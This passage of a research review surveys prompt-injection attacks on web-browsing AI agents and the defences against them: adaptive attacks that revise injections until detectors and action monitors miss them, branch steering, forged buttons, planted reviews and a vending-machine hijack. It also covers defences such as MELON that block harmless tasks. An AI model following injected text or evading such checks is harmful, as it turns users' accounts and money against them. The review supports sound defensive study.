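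Even BrowseSafe++, with its injections from live sites, contains only attacks that some filter or model could detect. An injection became a candidate only if the classifier or one of the 25 patterns flagged it, and the voting models then removed any candidate they did not identify as an injection. Later searches of the web for known phrases similarly miss injections that use other wording. About 96% of the injections in BrowseSafe++ are explicit, the style that detectors catch most easily. The set therefore cannot show how many subtler injections are on the web, or how many of those a detector would miss.

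Fixed sets of attacks also become outdated as new kinds of injection appear. Chen and colleagues sorted the live injections by type, position on the page and goal, and counted 481 different combinations by the end of 2025 and 614 by late September 2026. Since each injection has a date, researchers could train a detector on older attacks and test it on newer ones, which would be closer to real use.

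With a fixed set of attacks, the attacker also cannot respond to the filter. Liu and colleagues tried one such response by rewriting the WASP texts by hand to remove the explicit orders but keep their purpose. PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. They did not test whether agents still obeyed the rewritten texts, so some attacks that escaped detection may no longer have worked. BrowseSafe-Adapt, an automated attacker that Chen and colleagues built on their own test set, runs the agent after every revision to check whether the attack still works.

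## Experiments with attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows how a defence works can keep revising an attack until it gets through. Security engineers therefore assume that the attacker knows the defence, a rule that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. A defence that depends on a secret design fails once someone learns the design by reading a paper about it, inspecting the software or using trial and error. The rule allows secrets that the defender can easily replace, such as a password or a random label.

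One successful attack in an adaptive test proves that the defence can be beaten, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was weak or stopped early. The results therefore depend heavily on what the attacker knew, how many tries they had and what counted as success.

### Twelve defences tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection, and two to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a chatbot. Some of the attackers had a description of the defence from the original paper, and those facing a detector received its verdict and confidence score after each try. Nasr and colleagues allowed a lot of computing because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing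 that would take. In most of the prompt injection tests, success meant that an agent carried out the attacker's task in AgentDojo, the simulated office from 2024.

Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

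Trained detectors did little better. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four tested, including Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, because they are easy to install and they block unsophisticated attackers.

The defence MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that occur in both runs. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker did not know this, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how MELON worked.

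The researchers also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and together they beat every challenge. On a subset of challenges that both attempted, an automated attacker succeeded in 69% of cases and the people in 100%, but the comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of people against one program. All these results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and the agents used tools such as email instead of reading web pages.

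### Pop-ups revised for each defence

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) introduces AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark that tests defences against attackers who adapt to them. It contains 360 web pages with pop-ups, half for agents that receive only screenshots and half for agents that also receive a list of page elements. The attacker controls the pop-up and the page behind it, and knows the website, the user's task, and the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but has no access to the defence's weights.

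The attacker had up to ten rounds per page, with feedback after each. The researchers then ran the chosen version three more times. An attack succeeded only if the agent requested a file download, typed something into a fake sign-in page or granted a permission before the defence raised an alarm. This is a stricter test than the one in the 2024 pop-up study, which counted clicks on the pop-up.

The adaptive attacks had an average success rate of 91.87% across ten defence set-ups for screenshot agents and 91.99% across eleven for agents that also read page elements. The table compares these attacks with the fixed ones they started from. A range in the table covers several defences of the same type.

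| Defence | Screenshots only, fixed | Screenshots only, adaptive | With page elements, fixed | With page elements, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | not tested | 89.3% | not tested |
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| Other detectors | 91.5–92.0% | 95.9–96.9% | 87.0–89.3% | 92.0–95.9% |
| DeAction, an action check | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Warnings in the prompt | 96.5–98.7% | 98.7–99.3% | 89.4–93.7% | 94.8–97.4% |
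| Worked examples in the prompt | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

The averages overstate how much adaptation mattered here. Fixed attacks already succeeded an average of 78.2% of the time against screenshot agents and 81.4% against the others, because most defences hardly reduced their success. The "other detectors" in the table include WARD, which had caught every attack in four older public sets. Several of the tested defences cut success to almost zero on an older set of more explicit pop-ups, but new pop-ups defeated them even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence.

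SnapGuard's performance fell the most when attackers adapted, but its good score against fixed attacks was partly luck. Nearly all its alarms came from its test for unusually smooth images, which plain borders in the screenshots set off on most pages for agents with page elements. DeAction held up best for agents with page elements, but attacks still succeeded 74.1% of the time. It also raised false alarms in 43 of those agents' 60 runs on harmless pages.

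The researchers then retrained WARD on their own attack pages. The success rate of attacks on both kinds of agent fell to 0%, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for screenshot agents and to 76.7% for the others. The 0% appears to be for the fixed attacks, since Zhang, Zhong and colleagues compare it with the fixed-attack rates. An attacker who adapted to the retrained detector might do better.

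Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that anyone can download. Without a defence, it complied with about nine in ten attacks. The high rates are therefore weak evidence about products built on stronger models.

### Live injections, revised

BrowseSafe-Adapt tested seven agents, including some built on stronger models. Chen and colleagues gave each agent 1,024 tasks and started from injections in their own test set, most of which came from live websites. The attacker knew the page and the user's task, saw how the agent responded, and had up to 64 tries. An attack succeeded if the agent's answer or its changes to the simulated environment met a goal the researchers had set in advance.

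The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. After revision, they succeeded on 78.79% of tasks on average, ranging from 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5 to 95.41% against Kimi K2. GPT-5.5 had the second-lowest rate, at 65.23%. The attacker succeeded against all seven agents on 284 tasks (28%).

That average depends on which models the researchers chose, and three of the seven date from 2025. It also depends on the goals, most of which only required the agent to give a wrong or altered answer. For goals that required changing something, such as a file or a message, the rate was 7.90% for Claude Sonnet 5, 28.52% for GPT-5.5 and between 59.45% and 91.41% for the rest, with an average of about 63% across all seven. These lower figures are more relevant to a user who worries mainly about unwanted actions, though even 7.90% is high for an agent with access to a bank account.

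### A public competition

Automated attackers may miss ideas that people would think of. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, programming and screen use. Participants saw the agent's conversation so far, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could see the response before trying again. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and did not reveal it in its final reply.

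Attacks succeeded at least sometimes against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the eight scenarios where agents worked from screenshots, which are the closest to web browsing, the rates for these two models were 1.1% and 16.2%.

Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5. Only 0.5% of them worked, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). If each attempt had had an independent 0.5% chance and participants had spread them evenly, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios. The real attempts were not independent, and some scenarios were evidently much harder than others. For every model, including the strongest, the number of successful attacks kept growing roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to exploit.

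### Training models to resist

Developers can also train the agent's model to ignore injected instructions. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, an open model from researchers at Meta and elsewhere. Nasr and colleagues raised the rate to 96% by adapting their attacks. They compare this with earlier research on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed against new ones. Training helped the classifiers only when the attacks kept changing along with the model, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

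Two projects from 2026 train language models in this way. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) alternated between finding attacks that still worked on a model and training the model to resist them. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate for a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 36.4% to 4.2%. The model's utility rose from 63.2% to 77.9%, so it had not become safer by refusing tasks. Training on a fixed set of attacks instead gave an attack success rate of 9.7%.

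They also tested both defences on two suites of attacks that adapt to the defence. Attacks succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time against CODEL, compared with 18.9% and 17.45% against Meta-SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues reached a far higher rate against Meta-SecAlign, 96%. The attackers and test cases differed, and possibly the models too, so a low success rate for one adaptive attacker does not guarantee a low rate for another.

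OpenAI's project is much larger. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attacker model trained with about as much computing as OpenAI had used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, trained against many defending models at once. The defenders earned rewards for resisting its attacks and for finishing the user's task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

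GPT-Red could change only one tool response, such as a web page or email, or a few unprotected files. It usually saw the user's latest message and could test attacks on the target a limited number of times. In an internal copy of the public competition, it succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6 without any of the safeguards that OpenAI adds in its products. When OpenAI replayed the competition's human attacks on GPT-5.6, none worked.

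GPT-5.6 did worse on other attacks that OpenAI had kept out of training, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of them. OpenAI had set some of these aside because they had worked best against another model, so GPT-5.6 should do better against average attacks.

The figure of under 4% is an average over attempts, and the share of scenarios that an attacker eventually breaks can be much higher, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5. The test also used GPT-Red, the same attacker whose attacks had trained the model, so another attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may come up with kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not produce, and that GPT-Red has had less training on images, which matter for agents that read screenshots.

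BrowseSafe-Adapt, an outside study, tested GPT-5.5, which comes from an earlier stage of this work. OpenAI had used predecessors of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 resisted attacks much better than most of the other models tested, but the attacker still got it to make an unwanted change in 28.52% of the relevant tasks. BrowseSafe-Adapt did not test GPT-5.6.

### How close the best models are to solving the problem

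Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that fixed attacks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025, and that attacks written by people had nearly stopped working by autumn 2026. They tested their own automated attacker on 100 scenarios in which an agent had tools from two unrelated fields. In one scenario, the user wanted to book a tutoring session and the attacker wanted the agent to record a blood pressure reading. The attacker saw the agent's responses but not its private reasoning, and had up to 320 tries. An attack succeeded if the agent used the attacker's chosen tool with almost exactly the right details. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt by the strongest attacker, which ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

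| Model under attack | Resisted 150 tries | Resisted the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was much more resistant than the others, but the attacker broke 13 scenarios in the first 150 tries and another 21 in the remaining tries, so a test that stopped at 150 would have missed 21 of the 34 failures. When the attacker ran on one of the three Flash models instead, it broke none of the 100 scenarios in 150 tries. An unchanged defence that once scored perfectly may therefore fail if attackers gain access to better models.

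These figures probably overstate the danger to users in some respects. The researchers switched off the safeguards that Google runs around the model, and they deliberately chose harmless goals. A model that records a blood pressure reading might still refuse to send a password to a stranger. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker could combine several harmless steps into a harmful one. The scenarios also involved tools rather than web pages.

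In a small side test, the researchers attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside safeguards switched on. Their attacker broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries, while an older public attack broke 2. The test used different scenarios from the main experiment, a weaker attacker and far fewer tries, so it doesn't show how much the safeguards helped.

Some automated attacks do less well against large models. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested two methods on 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks in AgentDojo. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's actions in the simulated environment. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the method that could only send queries succeeded 45.2% of the time, and the method that used the model's weights succeeded 24.1% of the time.

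Against GPT-5, the query-based attacks succeeded about 5% of the time. At least one of four independent attempts succeeded on 30% of tasks. The two figures must be based on different measures of success, since four attempts at 5% each could give at most 20%. Attacks prepared on small open models worked poorly against GPT-5.

Models newer than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, resist better, but attackers have improved too. The DeepMind result suggests that the low attack success rates Hofer and colleagues reported reflect the limits of the attack methods they used as well as the strength of the model.

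### How much feedback a real attacker gets

The agent tests that stated a limit allowed attackers 10, 64 or 320 tries. That is few for someone who can subscribe to the same agent and send it to their own page. Such an attacker can practise in private and publish only the version that works. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence offers little security if a day of ordinary computing can defeat it.

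But the attackers in these tests often had more information than a real attacker would. Participants in the competition saw the agent's whole conversation, and the attackers in AdaptiveVPI and BrowseSafe-Adapt knew the user's task. Someone who plants a review on a shop's website does not know what each visitor has asked their agent to do. In the 2024 pop-up study, attacks succeeded far less often when the attacker had to guess the request. Dziemian and colleagues accept that their attackers knew more than most real ones would, and describe their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that must succeed in a single turn.

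A company can also hide a detector's confidence score and the model's reasoning from attackers, and it may notice an account that keeps testing attacks. Hiding the reasoning helped somewhat in the DeepMind study. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all 150 tries in 100% of scenarios when its reasoning was hidden and in 92% when it was visible. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target, the figures were 73% and 61%, so attacks still succeeded in more than a quarter of scenarios when the reasoning was hidden.

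If the product itself is too well guarded, the attacker can practise on another model. In AdaptiveVPI, pages that had worked on Qwen3-VL-8B also worked on two other open models an average of 83.9% to 94.7% of the time, without being tested on them first. Attacks transfer less well to stronger models. None of the competition attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. An attacker who wants to beat the best agents probably needs access to a similarly strong one.

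An attacker can prepare by practising on a simulation if it is close to the real system. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and a simulated version to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

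Once an attack works, the attacker can show it to every agent that visits the page, so how hard it was to find may matter little. But it will not work every time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, but many failed. A company that discovers the page can also block it or retrain its model, and the attacker then has to start searching again.

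## Experiments with defences that check or restrict actions

Attackers can keep rewording a page until it passes a filter, but to do harm they usually need the agent to act. Some defences therefore check or restrict the agent's actions, whatever the page contains.

A single shopping task shows how these defences differ. A user asks an agent to buy a well-reviewed kettle for under £40 from a shop where the user has an account and a saved card. Attackers have planted three reviews on the site:

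- The email order tells the agent to change the email address on the user's account.
- The forged button imitates a "load more reviews" button but has the element label of a one-click purchase button.
- The false praise recommends a poor kettle that costs £39.

### Comparing the action with the task

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents an action check called DeAction. DeAction accepts an action if it serves only the user's request, has no unauthorised or unwanted consequences, and could plausibly help to complete the task. A clumsy or unsuccessful action can still pass.

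Before each action runs, DeAction uses a language model to check it quickly and approve it if it is plainly a normal step, such as opening an email program to send an email. Other actions get a slower analysis, in which the model looks for planted instructions in the screenshot, works out what the click or keystroke means, predicts its consequences and decides whether it fits the task. If the action doesn't fit, DeAction sends the agent its reasons and the agent proposes something else, up to three times in the live tests.

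DeAction should stop the email instruction, because buying a kettle doesn't require a new email address. With the forged button, it might notice that the click would land on a purchase button, but the user did ask for a purchase. The false praise leads the agent to order a kettle under £40, which is what the user wanted. An attack that keeps the task but alters its data produces an action that fits the task, which is why a similar check, AlignmentCheck, approved most of the data injections by Choi and colleagues.

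Ning and colleagues tested DeAction on 2,264 recorded actions that people had labelled, 1,000 of them misaligned. With GPT-5.1 Thinking, it caught 76.8% of the misaligned actions, and 89.9% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it flagged about 7% of the acceptable actions. If errors were independent, a harmless task of 20 steps would have about a 75% chance of at least one false flag. DeAction's flags only make the agent try again, but this rate would be intolerable if each flag stopped the agent.

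They also ran DeAction with three agents on RedTeamCUA, a set of tasks with planted instructions, and measured utility on OSWorld.

| Agent | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DeAction | Utility, no defence | Utility, DeAction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 6% | 42.9% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% | 4% | 26.0% | 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% | 2% | 39.0% | 39.6% |

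The checks took 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds per step, about a quarter. The attacks were not tailored to DeAction, and most of the adapted pop-ups in the AdaptiveVPI benchmark got past it. Zhang and colleagues, who built that benchmark, point out that any check that relies on screenshots can miss a link's destination, which is in the HTML. A screenshot can show an ordinary "Continue" button without showing that it downloads a malicious file.

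### Repeating the step without the user's request

MELON, which Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, developed for agents that use tools such as email, tests whether the agent would have taken the same action without the user's request. If an attack has taken over the agent, its next action depends mostly on the attacker's text:

P(action | user's task, earlier actions, retrieved text) ≈ P(action | retrieved text)

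The software therefore runs each step twice. In the second run, it removes the earlier actions and replaces the user's request with a neutral one to summarise the retrieved text and carry out any instructions in it. It then converts the tool calls from both runs into vectors and stops the agent if the similarity between a call from the first run and one from the second is above 0.8. It also keeps the calls from the second runs of earlier steps, because an agent may do part of the user's task before turning to the attacker's.

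If MELON worked on web pages, the email order would probably produce the same action in both runs, and the software would stop the agent. But the forged button and the false praise contain no order for the masked run to follow. The agent acts on them only because the user wants a kettle, so MELON would probably miss both.

On AgentDojo, MELON cut the average success rate of four fixed attacks on GPT-4o from 16.1% to 0.2%, but utility also fell, from 80.4% to 68.0%. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON had missed on three now-old models. In 73% of them, the attacker needed only a misleading answer, such as advice to buy something expensive, so there was no harmful tool call for MELON to compare.

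MELON also stopped nine harmless tasks, all of which asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues reasonably regard such tasks as real security risks, but blocking them prevents the agent from helping a user with a to-do list.

Utility can fall much more with other models. When Yang and colleagues tested MELON on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the model's utility fell from 63.2% to 27.3% on AgentDojo but did not fall on another benchmark.

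Zhu and colleagues call their defence provable because of a bound for a version that averages *n* masked runs, each with a different neutral request. The chance of missing an attack is at most

exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

where μ is the expected similarity between the real and masked actions during an attack, and θ is the threshold. With 100 runs, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.03%. It assumes that the runs make independent errors, although they may all use the same model and the same text. It also assumes that μ stays above θ, which an attacker can prevent by making the masked run behave differently. The bound is therefore compatible with the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues, which usually beat the ordinary version of MELON.

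MELON is also hard to use with agents that click, according to *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026). A click at certain coordinates shows very little about what the agent is trying to do, unlike a call to send an email. The software also usually can't recreate a live desktop exactly for the second run.

### Permitted sites and actions

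A fixed rule, such as a list of permitted sites, applies no matter what an attacker writes, but it is only as good as the process that chooses the sites.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google applies such rules in its browser. The agent's main model reads pages and proposes actions. When it proposes using a new site, a separate gating function, which receives no untrusted page content, decides whether the site is relevant to the task. The design has one list of sites that the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Chrome does not show the agent content from any other site, including advertisements that a permitted page loads from elsewhere. It also limits web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an address can carry private data.

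Another model, the User Alignment Critic, then compares each proposed action with the user's goal. If the critic rejects an action, the main model has to plan again. Chrome's critic receives only metadata about the action, so text on the page cannot reach it directly, but it also has less context. An attacker can write text aimed at DeAction because it reads the screenshot.

In the kettle example, Chrome would permit the shop's site and should block an unrelated one. An attacker might still get the main model to propose a site that looks relevant, such as a fake price comparison, and the gating function might accept it. The email order needs no other site, so the critic or a request for confirmation would have to stop it. The forged button and the false praise also work within the shop's site.

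*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) raises the same objection to sandboxes, which limit the resources a program can use. If the sandbox permits email, injected text can still make an agent send private data in a plausible message. Narrower rules would prevent more harm, but someone has to write them for each site and task.

Chrome's first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) described the same main parts: the critic, limits on sites and human approval for high-stakes actions. Neither of Google's posts gives an attack success rate or measures lost utility, so they explain the design but not how well it works. Other companies have made different choices. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026) examined seven browsers with agents and found that, in the least restrictive ones, a successful injection on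 one site could expose content from another.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind, uses separate models to plan actions and to read untrusted text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A privileged model writes a complete plan from the user's request alone. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against a policy.

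This design guarantees control-flow integrity, meaning the agent can take only the actions in its plan. A plan for buying a kettle has no step for changing an email address, so an injected instruction to change the address can't add one. But untrusted text can still affect the data the plan uses, such as the name of the best-reviewed kettle. That is why CaMeL also needs information-flow control, and why the data injections by Choi and colleagues often worked until they switched on the strict version of that control.

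*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's injections with comparable task performance. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss of task completion in CaMeL and similar systems at up to 30%.

Strict separation is much harder on web pages, because the agent has to read untrusted material to choose what to click. In AgentDojo, a planner can write "send email" in advance, and the effect of that action is predictable. On a shop's website, the planner can't foresee whether a cookie banner will cover the page or where the purchase button will be, and the same click could open a picture or place an order, depending on the page.

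Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to screens by having the planner write branches for many situations. At each stage, a quarantined model describes the screen, a separate check compares the description with a condition such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the interpreter picks the matching branch. These plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. About half of the steps were alternatives that the agent never used.

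On OSWorld, the adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models, though it improved some small open models by up to 19%. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies on data because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to. An attacker could therefore mislead the quarantined model so that the interpreter takes a harmful branch of the approved plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner. The plan already included closing such banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and opened the attacker's site.

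### Limits for each branch

Zingrillo and colleagues designed COBRA to limit what each branch can do. Before the agent sees any page, the planner writes the branches and lists the sites, operations and values permitted in each. The agent can then click freely, but a proxy inspects the web request each click produces and blocks it if it breaks the limits. The request shows much more clearly than the click whether the agent is opening a picture or placing an order.

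The proxy can check particular operations and values only if it has an approved description of the site that lists what each kind of request does. Without one, it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. With a good description, the purchase branch for the kettle might permit one order, from this shop, for under £40. That would stop the agent from changing the email address or buying a £400 coffee machine, but not from buying the falsely praised £39 kettle.

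COBRA doesn't enforce even a limit of one order, because it checks requests one at a time and doesn't count how often the agent makes a permitted request. An attacker might therefore get the agent to order the same kettle twice. COBRA also doesn't check whether the agent chose the right branch.

On 74 attacks, branch steering succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against the adapted CaMeL. COBRA stopped every attack in the full benchmark and retained 97% of utility on tasks without attacks. Zingrillo and colleagues built the benchmark around COBRA's protections, so it is a good test of whether each part works but is less informative about attacks they did not anticipate. On four other benchmarks, COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks.

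### Hiding untrusted text

An agent can plan as it goes, without a complete plan in advance, if software hides untrusted text from the planning model. In Prudentia, the system that Kolluri and colleagues tested, the planning model receives a variable name in place of each piece of untrusted text. It can pass the variable to a quarantined model for a summary, or open it and read the text itself. Once it opens a variable, the software treats the planning model's whole context as untrusted, and every later action with serious consequences needs the user's approval.

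Prudentia tells the planner about these rules so that it can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES, an earlier system with hidden variables, and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action.

Kolluri and colleagues use this comparison to argue that studies have exaggerated the drawbacks of information-flow control. Those studies compared a protected agent that could never ask for help with an unprotected one that could do anything without asking. The objection is fair if a company would otherwise require approval for every serious action, but not if it would let an unprotected agent act alone.

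Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP's copies of GitLab and Reddit, with four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. Injections diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every model. However, the user tasks were unusually favourable to Prudentia, because the agent only had to upvote a post or add a comment, and could do both without reading any untrusted text. Avoiding untrusted text is harder when the task depends on it, as when choosing a kettle by its reviews.

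### Information-flow control for web pages

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to the wider web. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and is assumed to have accounts only on those sites. The operators then add security tags to the HTML. One tag records whether the operator vouches for a piece of content, and another lists who may read it. On the shop's page, the kettle's name and price would be trusted, the reviews untrusted, and the saved card readable only by the user and the shop. SPIDES treats everything on unlisted sites as untrusted and public.

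The software carries these tags over to the accessibility tree and replaces untrusted or private content with variables. The agent may see the kettle's price but only a variable in place of the review. If it opens the variable, SPIDES marks the agent's context as untrusted. If it opens private data, SPIDES restricts the context's readers to those allowed to see everything in it.

SPIDES applies up to two tests before an action runs. It treats an action as trusted if no untrusted content has influenced the agent's decision or the data the agent sends. It permits a data flow if the receiving site is allowed to read all the private data involved.

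| Action | When SPIDES allows it without approval |
|---|---|
| Reading the page | Always |
| Clicking, submitting or opening a page on a trusted site | The action is trusted |
| Doing the same on another site | The action is trusted or the flow is permitted |
| Filling in a form on any site without submitting it | The action is trusted or the flow is permitted |
| Running code | Never |

The rule is stricter for trusted sites because the agent can use the user's account there. If the user had named a particular kettle, the agent could buy it without opening the reviews, so neither the email order nor the forged button would reach the planner. To choose a kettle from its reviews, the agent would have to open them, and after that every click in the shop would need approval.

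Zverev and colleagues claim that any consequential action taken without human approval depends only on trusted data, whichever model runs the agent. This assumes that the tags are correct, the list of trusted sites is suitable and the browser is secure. An attacker who can insert a script into the shop's page can also change the tags.

The test used 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks (50 instruction injections and six data injections). When an instruction injection reached a model, the researchers replaced the model's response with the actions the attacker wanted, so that the test did not rely on the model's own resistance. They ran data injections against the real models because they couldn't predict every question the agent would ask about the data.

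No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of five recent models. SOPGuard, which asks for approval only when data crosses from one site to another, let through 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks. UCM, which hides untrusted text but returns limited answers such as a number or a choice from a list, stopped every instruction injection but let through 43.3% to 63.3% of data injections. The data injection rates are imprecise because there were only six such attacks, but they show that an attacker can do harm through a single number if the software stops tracking the number's source.

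The breakdown of results by type of task gives these overall utility figures:

| Model | No defence | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked some tasks when the main model received login details or phishing messages. SPIDES helped Claude Opus 5.5 partly by hiding that material, which avoided some of the blocks. The utility figures assume that the user approves every request on a harmless task, and SPIDES made an average of 1.84 requests per completed task. It roughly doubled the estimated cost per task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

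The greatest practical obstacle is adding and maintaining the tags. The researchers wrote them for their own 16 trusted sites, but a real shop would have to add them to its pages and keep them correct as the pages changed. Zverev and colleagues compare this work with providing accessibility information, which many sites already do. The comparison seems optimistic, because a missing image description inconveniences some users, while a review wrongly tagged as trusted could let an attacker use someone's account.

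The tags also may not distinguish between sending an address to the shop's delivery department and posting it in a public review on the same site, because they name whole sites as readers. SPIDES works from the accessibility tree, so it doesn't yet protect agents that rely on screenshots.

Still, information-flow control has an advantage over the detectors in the earlier experiments because its rules don't depend on an attack's wording. An attacker can test thousands of wordings against SPIDES, but it still requires approval for any action influenced by untrusted text. To succeed, the attacker must find a mistake in the tags or the software, a harmful action that the rules permit, or a user who approves the wrong request.

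### Asking the user

Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before purchases, messages and other actions with serious consequences. In Parker's example, the agent finds a T-shirt and adds it to the basket, then asks the user to complete the payment.

Handing the user the real payment page gives them better information than the vague confirmation message in the forged-label experiments. If the forged button has produced an unexpected order, the user can see it and refuse to pay. But if false praise has influenced the choice, the user sees a kettle for £39, as requested, and has no obvious reason to object.

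Neither Kolluri and colleagues nor Zverev and colleagues tested whether real people catch harmful requests. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would review and stop them, and Zverev and colleagues simulate a user who can always tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The attack success rates of zero therefore show that the software asks for approval before harmful actions, but not whether real users would refuse. If a user approved a harmful request, the attack would succeed.

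Frequent requests may make such mistakes more likely. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people get used to security prompts and approve them without much thought. If one task in 1,000 contained an attack that led to a harmful request, a user would see about 1,800 harmless requests for every harmful one, based on SPIDES's average of 1.84 requests per completed task.

Prudentia asks the user for approval less often by letting them endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once, and the agent can do all ten without asking again. With o4-mini on AgentDojo, Prudentia needed 19.2 interventions in total across the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). However, one mistaken endorsement can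 authorise several harmful actions. If a user endorses a long page of kettle reviews without noticing the injected email instruction, the software will trust that instruction along with the rest of the page.

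## Evidence from shipped browsers and live web pages

Most experiments so far used research set-ups rather than finished products. Companies have tested some of their own browser agents, outsiders have attacked others, and researchers have searched the live web for injections that people really planted.

### Anthropic's tests of its own agent

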